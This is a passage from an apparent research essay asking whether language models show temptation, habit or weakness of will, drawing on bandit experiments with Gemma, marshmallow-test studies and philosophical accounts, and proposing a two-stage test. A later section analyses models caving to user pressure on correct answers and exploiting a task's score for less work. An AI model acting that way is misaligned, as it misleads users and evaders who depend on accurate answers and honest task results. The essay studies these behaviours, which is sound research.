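One reply is that people also get their rankings from others. A patient can adopt a diet on a doctor's orders and then be tempted by cake. Developers train models to follow instructions, so Gemma may have adopted the UCB ranking for the length of the task. If it did, there should be some sign of this besides the calculation itself, such as the model recommending an untried button to another player, or planning before the game starts to try all ten. The experiment did not test for either. The standard game prompt also gave the goal of maximising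 total reward, so even an obedient model had two possible rankings to adopt.

The best sign that Gemma adopted the ranking is its remark "We'll explore these later". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to treat such remarks as weak evidence. It describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". After that reply, the model's state is identical in every run, so it can't have picked different numbers in different runs. If it later names a number, that isn't evidence that it chose the number earlier.

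Gemma wrote down its intention to explore later, but the harness passed only the list of presses and rewards to the next step. Gemma then had to form the plan again from scratch if it was to explore. Because the plan lasted only for a single response, there was no standing plan for a later preference to override.

The model may not have had a stable ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can reason well and still make choices that reveal no stable preference, and finds that models' economic preferences change with how the options are presented. Gemma's exploration also changed considerably when numbers replaced the colours. If a model ranks untried buttons first when it fills in a list of values and last when it names a button to press, the format may explain the difference. The difference would count as temptation only if it arose because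 the moment of choice had come.

### What pulled at the moment of choice

A ranking inferred from greedy presses can't then explain those presses. The same problem affects the values that Okcu and colleagues fitted to a model's moves in a maze, because some set of values would fit almost any regular behaviour, including a habit. Changing the size of the rewards would provide independent evidence. If a larger reward for green made the greedy press more likely, while the model still gave untried buttons the highest written values, the press would depend on something that the calculation did not.

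Another objection is that Gemma's plan and press came from one continuous response. The man at lunch smells the grill between breakfast and noon, whereas only Gemma's own text changed between its calculation and its press.

A defender of the temptation account could say that the text alone is enough to change how the model ranks its options, and that this may happen once it writes the heading "Action Selection" and has to act. This predicts late reversals, in which the model favours an untried button until shortly before the press. Late reversals were rare in the maze, where the chance that the model's preferred move would change by the next checkpoint fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. But the maze has no obviously tempting move, so it provides only a baseline.

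### Forced trial and commitment

The benefit of forced trial doesn't show that a model would choose it. Commitment is a decision an agent makes about its own later options, but in the experiment the researchers made the decision, and the model had no say and gave up nothing. Similarly, if a parent locks away the biscuits because they expect the child to take them, we can't infer what the child expects of itself.

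A defender can correctly reply that a naive agent would not ask for commitment even if it were tempted. But the defender then gives up the prediction that best distinguishes temptation from an ordinary preference for the familiar button.

A naive agent should misjudge its later behaviour. If researchers asked a model before the game how many of the ten buttons it would try, a naive model would predict ten and then try six. A model that correctly predicted six might just be acting on its preferences.

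Language models may be especially prone to naivety because they do not remember earlier games. A person who gives in every day has many chances to notice, but a model can learn about its lapses only from its prompt or training. Researchers would therefore have to give the model a record of its lapses before they could treat its refusal to commit as informative.

### Waiting for a larger reward

The closest experiments so far adapt the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each simulated minute, the agent answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the trial, while waiting to the end earned 2. The agents ate in 24.1% of trials, and about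 half of those ate at the first opportunity.

The temptation to eat came largely from the prompt, whereas the button game's prompt had supplied the plan. Many agents had a persona with an age and a liking for sweets. At any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. They were roughly 30 times as high for agents told that they craved sweets as for those with a neutral attitude. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly all the agents waited to the end. The agents that ate may therefore have been playing their parts well.

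Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, extended the test to eight model families and 84,540 trials. They sorted the last reasoning text of agents that ate early into seven kinds of reason. The table shows three of these kinds.

| Reason given | All early eaters | Ate in the first six steps | Ate in the last six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% | 42.6% | 16.0% |
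| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% | not given | 42.4% |
| Fatigue | 10.6% | not given | 19.7% |

The rise in fatigue is weak evidence that resisting takes effort, because the prompt repeatedly marks the passing of another minute, and people who write about long waits often mention getting tired. The reasons also varied with the persona. Craving accounted for 53.8% of the reasons given by "children" but only 18.7% of those given by "seniors", who mostly weighed pros and cons.

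To show the cost of self-control that Gul and Pesendorfer describe, researchers would need a model that reliably waits and still gives up points to have the marshmallow removed. Neither study can show this because the agents could only wait or eat.

The texts are more informative about open conflict. Bogdanov and colleagues searched them for statements in favour of waiting and statements in favour of eating, and found the two together in only about 1% of cases. The agents nearly always argued for what they were about to do. A search for fixed phrases will miss some conflicts, but the result suggests that these agents rarely acted against a judgment they were stating at the time.

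### Weakness of will

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether giving in to temptation means acting against one's judgment or changing it. Donald Davidson's 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* describes a person who intentionally does one thing while believing that he could do another and that the other would be better, all things considered. Davidson thought this irrational but possible. He distinguished this judgment, made in light of all the reasons, from the unconditional judgment that goes with the action, and thought the weak-willed person fails to bring the second into line with the first.

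Gemma meets this description only in part. It listed the untried buttons, so it had identified the alternative. But it ranked them higher only by the UCB rule, which is narrower than a judgment based on all the reasons, and then wrote that green had the highest value. Schmied and colleagues print a passage from its explanation after the press, which describes the untried buttons as "highly prioritized for exploration" and then adds that green is still worth another try. If this is a judgment and not just a justification after the fact, it is close to the conflict Davidson had in mind.

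The philosopher Richard Holton argues that ordinary weakness of will is abandoning a resolution too easily. A resolution is an intention that a person means to keep even when he feels inclined to break it. By the time he breaks it, his judgment has often shifted. Someone who resolved to have one drink may sincerely think, at the bar, that a second would be fine. If he has it, he is weak-willed even though he is not acting against his present judgment.

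Gemma's promise to explore "later" sounds like the start of such a shift, but the harness deleted the promise before the model could keep or break it. Contracts are a better place to look for abandoned resolutions, because the parties make them first and carry them out later. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke contracts when convenient "instead of resolutely following through", which it attributes to narrow self-interest. But the agents may have ranked self-interest first from the start, and someone who signs a contract intending to break it is not weak-willed.

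*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) applies the idea to beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic if it holds a belief that it thinks its evidence doesn't justify. In the paper's main example, an agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A generally reliable evaluator then mistakenly warns the agent that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion.

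Agolli argues that keeping the conclusion can be the better policy. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning, of which only 100 rest on sound reasoning. Guided by an internal signal that its self-assessment cannot use, the agent keeps 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. It gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one, so it scores 50. Its self-assessment rejects 101 of the conclusions it keeps, but 57 of these are sound. Forcing the agent to drop all 101 would lower its score to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases.

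The numbers are invented, and Agolli says there is no evidence yet that any current system is in this condition. But his point applies to the button game. With twenty buttons, models that left many untried had lower regret than UCB, so pressing a button against the calculated ranking may not be a mistake.

When an agent acts seconds after reasoning against the action, Davidson's account fits best, because a resolution has no time to lapse and the reasoning is still in the text. The account applies only if that reasoning expresses a judgment. Agolli warns that contradictory outputs alone don't prove that an agent has two attitudes. He would want to see each attitude change separately, in response to its own grounds, and affect what the agent does next.

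How well each of these accounts fits depends on when the model settles on a button. Suppose green was already the most probable press before the calculation began. Holton's account then fails for that response, because the model never formed a resolution to explore. Davidson's could still apply, since a man can reach for a cigarette, conclude that he shouldn't smoke it, and light it anyway. But if the calculation had no effect on the press, it may be mere commentary. Agolli's account, in which one process reaches a conclusion and another assesses it, would still fit, although it concerns beliefs rather than actions. If an untried button was the most probable press at first and green then overtook it, a shift of judgment would become much more plausible.

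Temptation in the economists' sense can still occur when a choice is settled early. A man may have decided on the burger before he starts listing the merits of the salad, and still have wished at breakfast that the restaurant didn't serve burgers. So researchers should look for the earlier ranking in a separate decision, not in the opening lines of the same response.

### Five behaviours with different structures

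Schmied and colleagues call greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap independent failure modes. The other trained habits differ from these and from each other. The table compares them on the two questions for which there is evidence.

| Behaviour | Did the model rank the other action higher? | What pulled at the moment of choice? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploration | by a rule from the prompt | a button that had paid | possible temptation |
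| Repeating a frequent action | no sign of it | nothing but repetition | habit |
| Returning to a familiar problem | no, it changed the problem | familiarity | habit of reasoning |
| Giving way to the user | yes, it gave the right answer first | the objection, or a wish to please | changed judgment or compliance |
| Exploiting the score | it could say what the user wanted | a higher score for less work | temptation or a steady preference |

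Repetition is the clearest evidence against a single explanation. The smallest Gemma model chose the most frequent button even though another had given a higher reward, so the button's only appeal was its frequency. The familiar puzzles also offered no reward for the wrong answer.

The best evidence of an earlier ranking comes from cases where the model gives way to the user, because it had committed to the right answer before the pressure began. It is less clear why the model then changed its answer. Agolli excludes such reversals from epistemic akrasia because the model gives up its original belief, and GPT 5.4 mini may have been revising its view. Llama's response to emotional appeals looks more like the pull of temptation, but a trained habit of agreeing would produce it too.

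Exploiting the score is the most obvious temptation, since the shortcut improves the result on the task's own measure. But an agent that says its plan is not what the user wanted is describing the user's preferences, and may itself have wanted the high score all along. Researchers could test this by letting the agent choose, before it starts, whether it can see the scoring program. An agent that steadily prefers high scores should choose to see it, while one that expects to be tempted and would rather work honestly should choose not to.

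### A two-stage bandit test

The same idea applies to the button game. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with language models, so the design and predictions below come from the models of temptation, habit and error. The game has ten buttons and 50 presses. The prompt states the goal as a high total reward and doesn't mention UCB.

1. In a separate conversation, the model writes a plan and predicts how many buttons it will try. It can then pay one point to have its first ten presses cover all ten buttons. Following Cofone's suggestion that researchers offer precommitment and flexibility together, it can instead pay one point to guarantee itself a free choice.
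2. The model plays, and the harness repeats the plan in every prompt so that it can't simply disappear. In one game out of five, the harness ignores a purchase of forced trial, refunds the point and lets the model play freely.
3. When the model has settled on a favourite while other buttons remain untried, the prompt announces that the favourite will pay nothing from now on. A separate question checks that the model has understood this.
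4. After each press, but before the reward, the harness shows the model its press beside its plan and lets it choose again for free.

The model must be able to buy forced trial for fewer points than it would gain. By the rough calculation for the ten-button game, trying every button lowers regret from about 37 to 33, so forced trial is worth about four points to a model that would otherwise stop at six or seven buttons. It is worth nothing to a model that would try them all anyway, so giving up points for it is a sign that the model expects not to try them all.

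| Cause of the greedy presses | Prediction of its own play | Pays for forced trial? | When the favourite pays nothing | When it can take back a press that breaks its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, foreseen | stops early | yes | moves to the next-best tried button | keeps the press, but may regret it later |
| Temptation, naive | tries all ten | no | moves to the next-best tried button | keeps the press, but may regret it later |
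| Habit | depends on whether it knows of the habit | only if it knows | keeps pressing the favourite for a while | takes it back if the comparison interrupts the habit |
| Random error | tries all ten, with a few slips | only if it expects costly slips | drops the favourite, with occasional slips | takes it back |
| Steady preference for familiar buttons | stops early | no | moves to the next-best tried button | the press doesn't break its plan |

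No single column is enough to identify temptation. A model that knows it has a habit may give up reward for a forced trial, just as a tempted model would, but unlike the tempted model it should keep pressing its favourite button after that button stops giving rewards. Naive temptation and a steady preference lead to the same presses, so only the model's prediction and plan distinguish them.

The games in which the harness ignores a purchase could also reveal that resisting takes effort. If a model regularly pays for forced trial but still tries all ten buttons when left free, lapses can't explain why it paid. The effort of resisting could explain it, but so could a mistaken expectation of lapsing. The model's predictions would help to separate these explanations, since a model that expects to lapse predicts that it will stop early.

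Some models may give up points for any restriction that sounds prudent, because their training text contains advice about self-control. Two comparisons would reveal this. In the game with twenty buttons, trying them all loses about four points compared with stopping at nine, so a sensible model should refuse a restriction that forces it to try every button, even if no points are deducted for accepting. Researchers could also offer to block a single button that has already given poor rewards. This would not help a tempted model, but it would slightly help one that presses buttons at random by mistake.

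Shuffling the names of the buttons between steps would be another way to test for habit. Schmied and colleagues did this in one of their conditions, partly to check that the biases they saw did not come only from particular colour words. A model with a habit of writing "green" should choose whichever button now has that name, while a model attracted by past rewards should choose the button that gave them, whatever it is now called.

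The most useful variation may be to show some models a record of their earlier games before they decide whether to pay for forced trial. If the record shows that a naive model planned to try ten buttons but stopped at six in every game, the model should lower its prediction and become more willing to pay. The record would not change the decision of a model with a steady preference for familiar buttons.
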